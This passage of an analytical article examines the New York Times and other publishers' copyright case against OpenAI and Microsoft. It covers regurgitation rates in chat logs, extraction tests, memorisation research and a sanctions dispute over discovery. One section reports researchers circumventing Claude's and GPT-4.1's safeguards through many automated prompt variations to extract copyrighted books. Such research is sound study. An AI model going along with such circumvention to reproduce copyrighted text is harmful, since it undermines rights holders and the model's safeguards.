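The publishers chose the ChatGPT sample from metadata, so it includes requests for recipes, emails and computer code. Microsoft's keywords removed most such conversations before the search began. If Copilot users had a billion conversations in total, and those outside the 8.2 million contained no shared text, the overall rate would be 0.006%, still 50 times OpenAI's figure. For the rate to fall to 0.00012%, the total would have to be about 50 billion conversations, close to the 60 billion records that OpenAI was storing for its much more popular product in May 2025.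 Selection therefore probably explains a large part of the gap but not all of it.

The required match length may explain some of the rest. Sixteen words are often less than one sentence of a newspaper article. A headline and the line below it can reach that length, so a user who asks Copilot for a news site's top stories could produce a match without receiving any of the articles. Requiring 30 words would exclude many such cases. OpenAI has not said publicly how long a passage had to be for its expert to count it.

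The source of the text matters most for interpreting the two numbers. The publishers' expert compared Copilot's answers with news content that Copilot had used to ground them, so the model had the words in its input when it wrote the answer. OpenAI offers its count as evidence that its models rarely repeat what they memorised in training. A model could copy a Times article it had just fetched even if it had never been trained on one.

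The comparison is slightly closer for CIR, which hired experts to search for its work in both products. The rate of 0.00062% in Copilot is almost 80 times the 0.000008% that OpenAI reports for CIR in ChatGPT. But the keywords still make matches more likely in the Copilot logs, and the tests may have differed.

### Microsoft's argument from the choice of logs

Microsoft argues that its choice of logs makes the results more favourable to it. According to The Verge, it calls these conversations "the most likely to contain News Plaintiffs' works", so if they seldom repeat an article, Copilot's other conversations should do so even less often. The company says Copilot rarely reproduces even full sentences from news articles and books.

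This reasoning is sound if the keywords find the conversations most likely to reproduce Times text. They probably do for retrieved text, because an answer based on a Times page will usually mention the newspaper or link to its site. They are less suited to finding memorised text, because someone can paste in half a paragraph and ask Copilot to continue it, and neither the request nor the answer has to name a website.

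The keywords would also have matched many conversations that had no chance of containing an article, such as questions about how to cancel a Times subscription or which websites review laptops. If a tenth of the logs included an answer grounded in one of the publishers' articles, 7.3% of those logs would have a 16-word match. That share would be more useful than 0.73% for judging how Copilot treats an article it has fetched, but calculating it requires a count of the grounded answers, which neither article gives.

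It is also hard to judge whether 59,545 is a small number without knowing how long the matches were. A log counts once whether Copilot repeated 16 words or 300. If nearly all the matches were close to the minimum, Microsoft could fairly say that they were no replacement for reading the article, but that would be much harder to argue if a few thousand were long passages.

The Times rejects Microsoft's conclusion. Its lead counsel, Ian Crosby, said the evidence shows Microsoft and OpenAI using Times journalism to build commercial products that can substitute for the newspaper's work, Abu-Fadel reports. In their October opposition, the publishers argued that grounding serves the same purpose as the articles, to deliver news to readers, according to PayAuthors. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* says they object to letting technology companies freely copy entire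 articles.

None of these points addresses the choice of logs. The publishers argue instead that a paraphrased article, like a verbatim copy, can leave readers with no need to open the original, so the number of matching words matters much less.

### How ChatGPT takes text from a web page

OpenAI added web browsing to ChatGPT because a model's training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff date. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's brief reproduces an exchange from 26 September 2024, in which a user asked when Hurricane Helene would make landfall. A model trained before the storm formed could not have answered from its training data.

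When ChatGPT searches the web, it can receive a publisher's text at two points. It first sends a query to Bing, which returns short snippets from an existing index built by Microsoft's crawler. It then takes longer excerpts from the pages it opens. The publishers accuse OpenAI's browsing tool of making infringing copies. OpenAI says that in over 96% of the alleged instances, it received only search results from Bing and never requested the page. This percentage covers copies made inside the system before ChatGPT answers, so it does not measure how often the answers repeat an article.

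When the model writes its answer, its input includes the excerpts along with the user's question. Copying from the input is much easier than copying from memory, because a passage usually has to appear many times in the training data before a model can reproduce it, while a single appearance in the input is enough. Training also teaches models to reuse words from earlier in a text, because names and phrases tend to recur within a document.

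OpenAI's filter against memorised passages would be of little help here, because it cannot yet contain an article that a newspaper published an hour ago.

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT takes only limited excerpts and combines facts from several pages. The measure most relevant to copying is its cap on how many words an answer may use from any one source, but OpenAI does not give the number where it describes the cap. A limit of 50 words would allow many passages that the publishers' expert would have counted in Copilot. The limit also seems to apply to each response separately, so a user who kept asking for more might receive several portions of the same article. If the model itself enforces the limit, as OpenAI's wording suggests, it may sometimes fail, as models do with other instructions.

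Some people have built tools to get at articles through this route. According to PPC Land, the publishers' brief lists custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up for particular tasks, such as "Bypass Paywall", "Remove Paywall" and "NYTimesGPT". Another, "Article Reader", summarises a paywalled article when given its web address. These names suggest some demand for articles without payment, which OpenAI plays down in its account of how people use ChatGPT.

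### Whether the count of 24 includes retrieved text

OpenAI does not say whether its expert included answers that used retrieval. Its memorandum suggests that he was counting memorised text. OpenAI introduces the count of 24 with a remark about training data and relies on the low rates when it defends pretraining. When it argues that browsing takes no more of an article than it needs, it cites the excerpts and the word limit instead.

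To identify text taken from live web pages, the expert would have had to check each match for signs of retrieval, such as a web search earlier in the conversation. Dates could also help, because a match from before OpenAI introduced browsing cannot be retrieved text.

Some of the passages the parties' experts identified may well have come from web pages. OpenAI's expert thought the source of most of the 68 alleged regurgitations would have been obvious to the user, perhaps because ChatGPT had linked to it, as it does after a search.

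What OpenAI can claim depends on whether its expert counted text that ChatGPT retrieved from web pages. If he did, the 24 passages include both retrieved and memorised text, and the number memorised may be lower. If he didn't, all 24 were memorised, and any passages copied from web pages would be additional. In both cases, OpenAI can say that he found no more than 24 memorised passages. It can say that he found just 24 cases of ChatGPT giving users verbatim text from the publishers' articles only if he included retrieved text.

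As a rough check, suppose that one in 1,000 conversations in the ChatGPT sample would have matched Microsoft's keywords, and that ChatGPT copied as often in those conversations as Copilot did. The sample would then contain about 145 conversations with a 16-word match. The expected number would fall to 24 if only about one conversation in 6,000 matched the keywords. If the count of 24 included retrieved text, it was plausibly this low because such conversations were very rare, because ChatGPT copied less than Copilot, or because OpenAI's expert required longer matches.

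The share of the 20 million conversations that used retrieval does not appear to be public. The public copy of the publishers' sanctions motion also omits their estimate of how much OpenAI's replacements reduced that share. Without the share, nobody outside the case can calculate how often ChatGPT copied from a page after fetching it.

The publishers' own decisions also reduced retrieval from their websites. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that websites could block its browsing tool by adding two lines to robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may open. OpenAI says The Times waited nearly a year to add those lines and then, in April 2024, set its servers to refuse the tool's requests. PPC Land reports The Intercept blocked the tool in January 2024. The public copy of OpenAI's memorandum omits the dates for the other three plaintiffs.

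If ChatGPT's browsing tool respected these blocks, it could fetch pages from the Times's website for only about 12 of the 24 months in the sample. ChatGPT had no browsing tool for the first few months, and the newspaper blocked it for roughly the last eight. During those eight months, ChatGPT could still receive snippets of Times articles from Bing, which uses a separate crawler, or find copies of the articles on other websites. A low count of retrieved Times text would partly reflect the newspaper's block, and would be a poor guide to what ChatGPT does with a news site that allows it access.

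## Tests that prompt the models to reproduce articles

An extraction test measures how much text a model can reproduce. The tester deliberately prompts the model for a known text and compares its answers with the original. A search of stored conversations only shows how often users received copied text, and most users never try to extract any.

Prompting a model to reproduce articles and searching its logs for copies can give very different results without either being wrong. A model might be able to recite 10,000 Times articles to anyone who typed in their opening sentences, but if nobody in a sample of 20 million conversations did so, a search of the logs would find no copies. Conversely, a model that has memorised only a few passages would do badly in a test of random articles, but its logs would contain many copies if users often asked about those passages. OpenAI therefore can't use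 its low log rate to refute a high extraction result, nor can the publishers do the reverse.

### Exhibit J to the Times's complaint

The Times included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles in Exhibit J to its complaint. According to the exhibit, as reported in IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), the Times obtained them by prompting ChatGPT with the first few words or sentences of each article.

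OpenAI accused the Times of using "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use". The Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". OpenAI described regurgitation as "a rare bug" in a January 2024 blog post, which the News Plaintiffs quote. Law360 reports that Microsoft argued in March 2024 that the Times had no "real" examples of infringement.

Even contrived prompts can show what a model has memorised. Without web access, a model that never learned an article has almost no chance of continuing it word for word for several paragraphs. The objection that the prompts were contrived is much stronger when the tests are used as evidence of what users do, since few people who have the opening of an article would think to ask a chatbot for the rest. A reader who has just hit a paywall might, because many news sites show the first lines of an article for free.

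Exhibit J also doesn't include failed attempts, so it doesn't show whether each example took one or two prompts, which would make the articles easy to obtain, or thousands, in which case hardly any user would have obtained one. In March 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Wang to order the publishers to hand over the prompts and outputs used to create the exhibit and to let OpenAI question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). If those records include the failed attempts, someone could calculate a success rate from them.

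### The tests by OpenAI's expert

By 2026, experts on both sides had run much larger tests. The table uses figures from OpenAI's September memorandum, which summarises those tests. The numbers per article are calculated by dividing those figures.

| Test | Articles | Prompts or outputs | Per article | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, random articles | 710 | Over 68,000 outputs | About 96 | No regurgitation |
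| OpenAI's expert, "adversarial" prompts | 19 | Over 9,400 prompts | About 495 | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Not stated | Over 250 million prompts | About 23, if they tried all 10.8 million | Parts of under 2.6% of articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

In the test of 710 articles, the expert submitted prompts "about" works that he had selected at random. OpenAI does not describe the prompts further, although their wording could determine the result. A model asked what an article reported will normally answer in its own words, and one asked for the full text will normally refuse. Neither response would show whether the model had memorised the article.

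Because the expert selected the articles at random, most were probably also hard to reproduce. If the sample was proportional to the whole list, about 400 articles came from the Times. Two-thirds of those would date from before 1981, and no more than about 20 from after OpenAI's founding in December 2015. PPC Land reports that the publishers' own experts place only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million asserted works in the training data, so around 300 of the 710 articles may never have been in the data for a model to memorise.

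Testing a random sample of 710 articles is a reasonable way to learn whether ChatGPT will reproduce a typical article from the list of asserted works, but a poor way to find exceptions. When none of the 710 is reproduced, the true share could still be as high as 0.42% at 95% confidence, or about 45,000 works. Collecting 96 outputs for each article does little to narrow this range, because the model won't reproduce an article it hasn't memorised, however many times it is prompted.

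For the second test, the expert picked one article from each of 19 outlets and used techniques intended to induce regurgitation. OpenAI says no ordinary user would think of these techniques. It reports that ChatGPT regurgitated "on average only 2.3%" of the content.

In a 600-word article, 2.3% is 14 words. If ChatGPT had reproduced that much of every article, the passages would have been too short to count under any matching rule the parties have made public, so the results were probably uneven. The average would still be 2.3% if ChatGPT had reproduced 44% of one article, or about 260 words, and nothing from the other 18. If the expert averaged over prompts instead of articles, the same figure could mean that ChatGPT produced complete articles in about 216 of the 9,400 attempts and nothing in the others. OpenAI would presumably describe such a result differently, but the average alone does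 not rule it out.

Nineteen articles are also too few to represent 10.8 million. Each outlet supplied one article, so the Times made up about 5% of the test, although it accounts for 56% of the asserted works.

### The publishers' 250 million prompts

The publishers' experts tried far more articles. OpenAI objects that the experts used models that are not public and settings that are available only through the API. This weakens the tests as evidence of what ChatGPT's users received. It matters less for measuring memorisation, because a tester then has good reason to remove anything that might hide what the model has learned.

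The Class Plaintiffs, who are book authors, quote an OpenAI presentation in their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). In it, the company described its training objective as making "models want to regurgitate" their training text. OpenAI's safeguards are meant to counteract that tendency, so a test of a model with the safeguards in place measures the combined effect of the tendency and the safeguards.

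The low percentages that OpenAI emphasises could still represent many articles. Slightly under 2.6% of 10.8 million could be as many as 280,000 articles, or up to 4.5% of the 6.3 million works that the publishers' experts say are in the training data. The share could be higher still if the experts tried only some of the articles and OpenAI calculated its percentage from all of them.

The average of 4.4% covers only the articles from which the experts extracted some text. It amounts to about 26 words of a 600-word article, or roughly one sentence, but some copies could be much longer. If each of the 280,000 articles had 600 words and yielded at least 16 of them, about one in 56, or some 5,000 articles, could have been reproduced in full without raising the average above 4.4%. Nothing in the memorandum suggests that this happened. OpenAI could have ruled it out by giving the longest passage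 or the highest percentage for any article, but its summary of these tests includes neither.

Over all the articles, including those that yielded nothing, the publishers' experts extracted at most 0.11% of the text (2.6% of 4.4%). OpenAI's expert extracted 2.3%, about 20 times as much. He used hundreds of prompts per article, while the publishers' experts may have used only about 23, which could explain much of the difference. He may also have counted shorter passages or picked easier articles. If the extra prompts are the reason, a determined person could partly extract more than the 2.6% of articles that the publishers' experts did.

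If 2.6% of articles are partly extractable, as the publishers' result suggests, about 18 of the 710 articles that OpenAI's expert tested should be too, yet he obtained nothing from any of the 710. If his prompts resembled what users write, this supports OpenAI's claim that people do not come across memorised text by asking about an article in the usual way.

All these figures for the publishers' tests come from OpenAI, their opponent in the case. PPC Land's account of the publishers' 92-page brief includes no prompting results, and it reports that redactions cover much of what each side considers its strongest material. The book authors (the Class Plaintiffs) argue in a section of their brief that the models reproduce their books to users, but almost all of that section is blacked out in the public copy. Until the expert reports become public, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI chose the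 averages that suited it best.

OpenAI may have better evidence from the tests it ran when it built its regurgitation filter. The News Plaintiffs accuse it of concealing relevant analyses, which the public copy of their motion does not describe. They asked the court to make OpenAI produce or list any evaluations it had run since the lawsuit began. The court refused but left them free to ask again.

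### Extraction of books from other models

Academic researchers have published their methods and results in more detail, though mostly for books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so researchers can calculate the probability that it will produce a passage instead of estimating it by prompting the model thousands of times.

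The researchers took a stretch of 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, which is about 38 words. They repeated this every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. Even that threshold requires a probability of about 87% on average for each of the 50 correct tokens.

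Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost completely. Cooper and colleagues generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words. An average over all 200 books would have hidden this result. They point out that copyright law generally considers infringement of specific works, whereas earlier research mostly reported average rates. Their criticism also applies to the averages of 2.3% and 4.4% in OpenAI's memorandum.

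They also distinguish between whether a model can produce a copy and how often it does. They write that the practical risk may be limited if someone needs thousands of prompts to get one copy. But the number of attempts depends on the settings. In later work, they found that a model that always uses a fixed procedure to choose each token can often produce a near-verbatim version of such a passage on the first try. This is one reason to take the publishers' API tests seriously, since businesses that build products on the API can change settings that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot.

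*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to get around the safeguards by automatically trying many variations of the request. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

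| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The researchers used different settings for each model and warn against treating the results as a ranking. They chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorised, yet most of their experiments yielded no more than 10% of a book.

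OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% of the Harry Potter book, by far the least of the models tested, and getting it to start took 5,179 attempts, against 258 for Claude. This is independent evidence that OpenAI's safeguards make extraction harder. But 4.0% of the novel is about 3,200 words, more than five 600-word newspaper articles. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and Ahmed and colleagues stress that a refusal does not show that the model lacks the rest. GPT-4.1 is also not one of the seven models in the lawsuit, though ChatGPT's earlier GPT-3.5 is. Ahmed and colleagues note that researchers in 2023 extracted an exact passage of slightly over 4,000 characters from GPT-3.5, roughly the length of a news article.

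*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on additional examples, activates verbatim recall of copyrighted books, with results for GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. A low rate of reproduction by a consumer chatbot may therefore be weak evidence of what its parameters contain. This matters for the publishers' argument that the model itself is a copy of their works, an argument that does not depend on any user having received a copy.

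These researchers use stricter rules than the experts probably did for the logs. Ahmed and colleagues accepted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, to avoid counting coincidences, and other studies usually require at least about 38. The two longest passages that OpenAI reports for the news cases are 43 and 29 words long, so some of the 24 instances may be too short for these researchers to accept as proof of memorisation.

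Models may not have memorised newspaper archives as well as *Harry Potter*, which fans have quoted widely online. Memorisation also increases with model size, according to earlier research reviewed in *ParaPO* (2025).

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) prompted small research models with the first 128 to 512 tokens of Times articles. The models reproduced little of what followed, and the scores hardly differed between the versions listed, including one trained on data with news removed. Commercial models are much larger, so they may have memorised more. GPT-4o, one of the models in the lawsuit, scored 89.8% on the paper's multiple-choice quiz based on Times articles. It could have learned many of the answers elsewhere, but the result suggests that a model can contain much of the information the Times reported even if it seldom repeats the newspaper's sentences.

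### Copied text in answers to ordinary requests

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) measured how much models repeat existing text when users aren't trying to obtain copies, as they are in extraction tests. It compared the models' answers to 3,696 prompts for everyday writing tasks, such as essays, reviews and tutorials, with 10 terabytes of text from the web. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo, all of which are part of the lawsuit.

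On average, between 7% and 15% of a model's output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. Rates were similar in more than 70,000 real conversations from two public collections, which mostly involved older models. Fifty characters is about eight words, so many of these matches were common phrases. But people writing on similar topics generally repeated less, and at least half of their texts contained no such string.

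Longer matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of the models' texts contained a matching string of 100 characters, close to the 16-word minimum in Microsoft's figures for news. About 0.01% contained a string of 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. The longest match came in response to a request for a tutorial on setting up a web server.

OpenAI's expert found one instance for every 833,000 conversations in the ChatGPT logs. The rate of 1,000-character matches in the 2024 study was about 83 times as high, even though the passages were much longer and each text was a single answer rather than a whole conversation. The study's writing tasks probably produced more copying than typical conversations do, but the main reason for the gap is likely the text each search covered. Aerni and colleagues looked for matches with any text on a large part of the web, including standard instructions that thousands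 of sites repeat, while OpenAI's expert looked only for matches with the publishers' articles. The count of 24 therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT repeats existing text in general.

The study also included requests for news articles about real events. The share of copied text was almost twice as high for events before a model's training cutoff as for events after it. Stock journalistic phrases would appear in both groups, so much of the difference probably comes from what the models had memorised about the earlier events. A search for long passages would miss most of that overlap, because a story can contain many eight-word fragments of earlier reporting without sharing 16 consecutive words with any one article.

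## The dispute over whether OpenAI may use the sample

On 9 July 2026, eight weeks before OpenAI reported the 24 reproductions, the publishers asked the court to bar the company from relying on the 20 million conversations "for any purpose". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that The New York Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations made the request. If the court grants it, OpenAI could be unable to use either its own count or the low rates that the publishers' experts found in the same conversations.

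The News Plaintiffs also want the court to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and grounding, or would have if OpenAI had produced them properly. They want the court to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise and to tell a jury that it must accept the finding. They also want OpenAI to pay the lawyers and experts who worked to get the evidence. The Free Speech Center puts the Times's spending on its lawsuits against AI companies, including a separate case against Perplexity, at more than $28 million.

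### What Project Giraffe could search

The publishers mainly accuse OpenAI of saying for two years that it could not readily search its logs, although it had already built tools to do so. They base this on Project Giraffe, the internal project behind the regurgitation filter. By their account, the work began in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. After the launch, Giraffe's staff collected tens of millions of conversations (78 million by June 2023) and built software to remove identifying details from them. They also built tools to search the training data for the publishers' articles and to run tests that OpenAI called evaluations. OpenAI ran some of these tests in May and June 2023, shortly after the Times wrote to complain about its use of articles, and more in 2024.

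The publishers set this history against a series of statements from OpenAI:

| Date | What OpenAI or its witness said |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI has no existing technology for keeping only the conversations that refer to the publishers' content. |
| March 2025 | It has no existing tool that can search for the publishers' "intellectual property", and building one would take at least several months. |
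| May 2025 | It has no mechanism that could search a large set of logs for specific content, even after decompressing them. |
| August 2025 | A sample of 20 million is far larger than any dataset that the witness has "previously scrubbed" with the company's de-identification tool. |

Some of these statements could be literally true. OpenAI keeps most of its logs in a compressed archive of tens of billions of records, while Giraffe worked on a much smaller collection that its staff had already prepared. A tool that can check 78 million conversations for a list of known passages may not be able to check the whole archive for 10.8 million articles. The August statement covers only datasets that the witness had processed himself with one tool, so a colleague may have prepared the 78 million conversations.

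The May statement is the hardest to defend. It covers decompressed logs, and Giraffe's collection seems to have consisted of decompressed logs. If Giraffe's tools could search that collection for specific passages, OpenAI already had part of the system that its witness said engineers would need to design.

Outsiders can't check whether the tools could do this, because most of the testimony about the tests is redacted in the public copy of the motion. The publishers write that OpenAI told the court in February 2026 that it had not searched the 78 million logs, but the end of that sentence is also redacted and may limit the denial to one kind of search.

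OpenAI disclosed the project's name in June 2024, when it sent the publishers a list of search terms that included "Giraffe". The publishers asked about specific Giraffe datasets in February 2025, and that June they told the court they believed one dataset contained a regurgitation analysis of real conversations. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the belief "was mistaken". The publishers now say that dataset was the collection of 78 million. Since the publishers did ask about the datasets, their accusation is mostly about whether OpenAI answered honestly.

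Giraffe's results could also help in judging the count of 24, because they might include an earlier measurement of how often ChatGPT repeated text, some of it from before the lawsuit. However, lawyers were involved in the project, and OpenAI's list of privileged documents describes one item as prepared at the direction of its outside counsel. Legal privilege may let OpenAI withhold the results of such work, but would not let it deny that the tools existed.

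### The witness's two depositions

When a party to a US lawsuit questions a company under oath, the company chooses a person to speak for it. That person's answers bind the company, so it must prepare him to give the information it has, including facts he does not personally know. OpenAI chose Vincent Monaco to testify on three topics related to regurgitation and Giraffe. It had said he knew more about Giraffe than any of its other engineers, according to a Daily News report reposted in Currier (2026), *Judge slams key OpenAI witness in copyright infringement case for 'hazy recollections'*.

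Monaco testified for OpenAI on 27 January 2026. In *Opinion & Order re*, Wang (2026) found that Monaco had not been adequately prepared. He estimated that he had spent two to five hours preparing, and he had spoken only to his lawyers. He said "don't know" more than 40 times. He could not say how many evaluations OpenAI had run on its filter, or whether the filter contained the Times's articles. When asked whether he and three named colleagues had done most of the work on Giraffe, he paused for about 18 seconds and said he couldn't tell.

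Wang also criticised OpenAI's lawyer, who objected more than 200 times that day. She found that the objections and the answers that followed had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. She had first announced these findings in March, in the order that gave the publishers the 88 million older conversations. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI copyright cases, quotes that order.

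But Wang did not find that Monaco or OpenAI had deliberately concealed anything. She wrote that it was unclear whether the poor answers came from too little preparation, the wrong preparation, a misunderstanding of the rule, or some combination. She noted that courts penalise a company for such testimony only when the failings are "egregious". OpenAI agreed to make Monaco available for another three and a half hours on 8 April, and Wang expected this to fix the problem. She put off deciding on sanctions, which she said could include treating some of his answers as admissions by OpenAI.

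The publishers say that in this second session Monaco admitted OpenAI could search its logs and had assembled the two collections that make up the 88 million. If so, they learned much of what they had missed in January, but only after fact discovery had closed. The first deposition is a good reason to make OpenAI pay for the second, but a weaker reason to exclude 20 million conversations, because what Monaco left out in January does not change what those conversations contain.

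In their motion, the publishers mix the court's findings with their own allegations. The main ones have the following status:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI did not adequately prepare Monaco for his first deposition | Finding by Wang |
| Its lawyer's objections impeded that deposition | Finding by Wang |
| Heavy redaction made the first production of the sample "unusable" | Wang's remark at a hearing |
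| OpenAI disobeyed the preservation order of May 2025 | Allegation; Wang has called compliance an "ongoing issue" |
| OpenAI could already search its logs for the publishers' articles | Allegation, based on testimony that is mostly redacted |
| OpenAI deleted logs to keep them out of the case | Allegation |

### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI filed its opposition in mid-August. According to MLex, it called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" producing evidence. The publishers quote and attack more specific answers that OpenAI gave earlier in the year.

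OpenAI told the court that Giraffe's analysis was meant "to answer a different question" from the publishers', although it acknowledged that the two were closely related. It also said it could not search "all its outputs for any training data". This is plausible for a project that built a filter, because engineers testing a filter want to know how often answers contain the passages on its list and how often it blocks harmless text. At his first deposition, Monaco could describe the list only as including "the first few sentences" of something redacted in the public order. If the list held only the openings of articles, a test based on it would miss a paragraph copied from the middle, so the resulting rate would not be comparable to 24 in 20 million.

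This doesn't fully answer the accusation, because the publishers had asked for documents about OpenAI's ability to identify conversations in which ChatGPT output copyrighted text. An analysis can be relevant to that request even if the publishers would have chosen a different question to study.

OpenAI has defended its handling of log preservation since 2025 by arguing that it followed its users' choices and kept tens of billions of other conversations. In a partial agreement with the publishers, a stipulation filed that October in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025), OpenAI said it would keep future logs from accounts associated with internet domains the publishers had listed. But the two sides expressly left their duties under Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic data, unchanged. OpenAI therefore can't use the agreement to show that the publishers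 gave up their complaint about earlier deletions.

The two sides disagree about whether the publishers suffered prejudice, meaning harm to their case. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the 78 million conversations came from "the same universe" of data as the sample. If so, the publishers lost little by not having them sooner. They reply that OpenAI made false statements about cost, which pushed them into accepting 20 million conversations when they had asked for 120 million.

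OpenAI has the better argument on the rate of memorised text. There is no reason to expect a larger sample to show a very different rate, and the publishers' experts had time to search the smaller one. OpenAI's argument is much weaker for retrieval, which the older collections do not cover.

### What the rules require

The publishers rely mainly on three parts of Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Each requires them to prove something different.

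| Rule | What the publishers must show | What the court may do |
|---|---|---|
| 37(b) | OpenAI disobeyed an order about discovery | Exclude evidence, treat facts as established, or impose other penalties, usually with costs |
| 37(e)(1) | OpenAI lost electronic data that it should have taken reasonable steps to keep, nothing can replace the data, and the loss harmed the publishers' case | Take steps "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" |
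| 37(e)(2) | The same kind of loss, and OpenAI intended to deprive the publishers of the data | Presume that the data was unfavourable to OpenAI, tell a jury to do so, or decide the case against OpenAI |

Rule 37(b) is probably the publishers' best route to excluding the sample, because it does not require bad faith. Wang's May 2025 order was explicit, and the publishers say that some of the conversations they selected disappeared while it was in force. Before choosing a penalty, a court considers why the party disobeyed, whether a milder penalty would work, how long the disobedience lasted, and whether the party had been warned. Before excluding evidence, the court also considers how important the evidence is and whether more time would solve the problem.

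The publishers compare OpenAI to the Russian broadcasters in *Channel One Russia v. Infomir*, a 2019 decision from the same court. The broadcasters had withheld an important computer file for more than two years despite several orders, and the court barred them from using it. OpenAI also produced its logs late, and at first in a form that Wang found unusable. But the publishers' experts managed to search the logs and report results, so the delay harmed the publishers less than if OpenAI had first revealed the conversations at trial.

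Rule 37(e)(1) covers only data that is permanently lost. The publishers complain that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations on at least two dozen occasions after the Times sued. Compression made those logs expensive to search but did not destroy them, and OpenAI produced the sample of 20 million by decompressing part of the archive. The deleted conversations are therefore a stronger basis for a claim under the rule than the compressed ones.

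Even for those, the remedy must be proportionate to the harm. The publishers cite *Medcenter Holdings v. WebMD*, in which a court in 2024 barred a publisher from offering evidence derived from lost data. OpenAI's expert instead counted matches in conversations that survived. The losses make those conversations less representative, and the court could address this by forbidding OpenAI to call the sample representative or by telling a jury what is missing.

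Rule 37(e)(2) requires proof that OpenAI more likely than not meant to deprive the publishers of the evidence. The publishers argue that OpenAI knew it had search tools, denied having them, and kept deleting. They also cite Judge Stein's own 2021 opinion, in which he wrote that a court may infer intent from a party's failure to preserve documents even if the party has a credible explanation.

OpenAI can explain the deletions before May 2025. It deleted the conversations that users asked it to delete, whether or not they contained an article, which would be an inefficient way to hide copying. This explanation is weaker for deletions after 13 May, because Wang had by then ordered OpenAI to keep those conversations. If the full transcript of Monaco's testimony confirms that the company took no steps to comply, the testimony is good evidence of wilful disobedience under Rule 37(b). More evidence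 would be needed to prove that OpenAI wanted to withhold the logs from the publishers, since it might have disobeyed to save money or protect its users.

The request for a finding of "substantial and systematic" regurgitation faces another obstacle. To the extent that it concerns logs that no longer exist, the finding would work much like the presumption in Rule 37(e)(2). The committee that drafted the current rule warned in its 2015 notes that courts should not use 37(e)(1) to achieve the same effect without proof of intent. It also wrote that the rule bars courts from relying on their inherent authority to decide when such measures are available for lost data, yet the publishers offer that authority as a fallback. The publishers also argue that OpenAI withheld its Giraffe evaluations and other evidence that still exists. Those complaints do not depend on lost data, so they may be a better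 basis for the finding.

### Whether the publishers may use the sample themselves

The publishers ask the court to let them keep using the sample for a "limited purpose", such as showing how OpenAI's products work and use the publishers' articles. They say they need it because OpenAI told them it has no documentation explaining all the fields in its logs.

Part of this distinction is sound, because someone can consistently accept the examples and reject the rate. A single authentic conversation can prove that ChatGPT fetched a Times article and repeated two paragraphs of it, regardless of how the rest of the sample was chosen. But the rate of 0.00012% describes ChatGPT as a whole only if the sample is representative.

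The publishers' proposed ban on using the sample "for any purpose" would also stop OpenAI from showing how its product works. If the publishers presented a conversation in which ChatGPT copied an article, OpenAI might be unable to respond with similar conversations in which ChatGPT summarised the news in its own words and linked to the source. A fairer rule would let both sides use examples from the sample but not rates calculated from it.

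The publishers also want a finding that regurgitation was "substantial and systematic", which is a claim about frequency. If the sample is too distorted to show that copying was rare, it can't support this finding either. The publishers can avoid this contradiction only by treating the finding as a penalty for OpenAI's conduct, without claiming that the surviving logs prove it. A jury told to accept the finding might still think the logs prove it.

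Excluding the count could also mislead a jury. Jurors shown ten conversations containing copied articles might overestimate how common such copying is if they don't know that the conversations came from a search of 20 million. The count has known defects, but correcting them is unlikely to turn a tiny rate into a large one.

The court would probably learn more from the count with its defects disclosed than from no count. It could let OpenAI present the number but require the company to disclose how many conversations it replaced and why, and forbid it to call the sample representative of all ChatGPT use. The case for barring any claim about how rarely ChatGPT copies from web pages is stronger, because the publishers say the losses were concentrated in conversations that used retrieval. If their expert's redacted estimate shows that most of those conversations disappeared, the court would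 have good reason to exclude any copying rate for retrieval.

### The claims against Microsoft and the pending rulings

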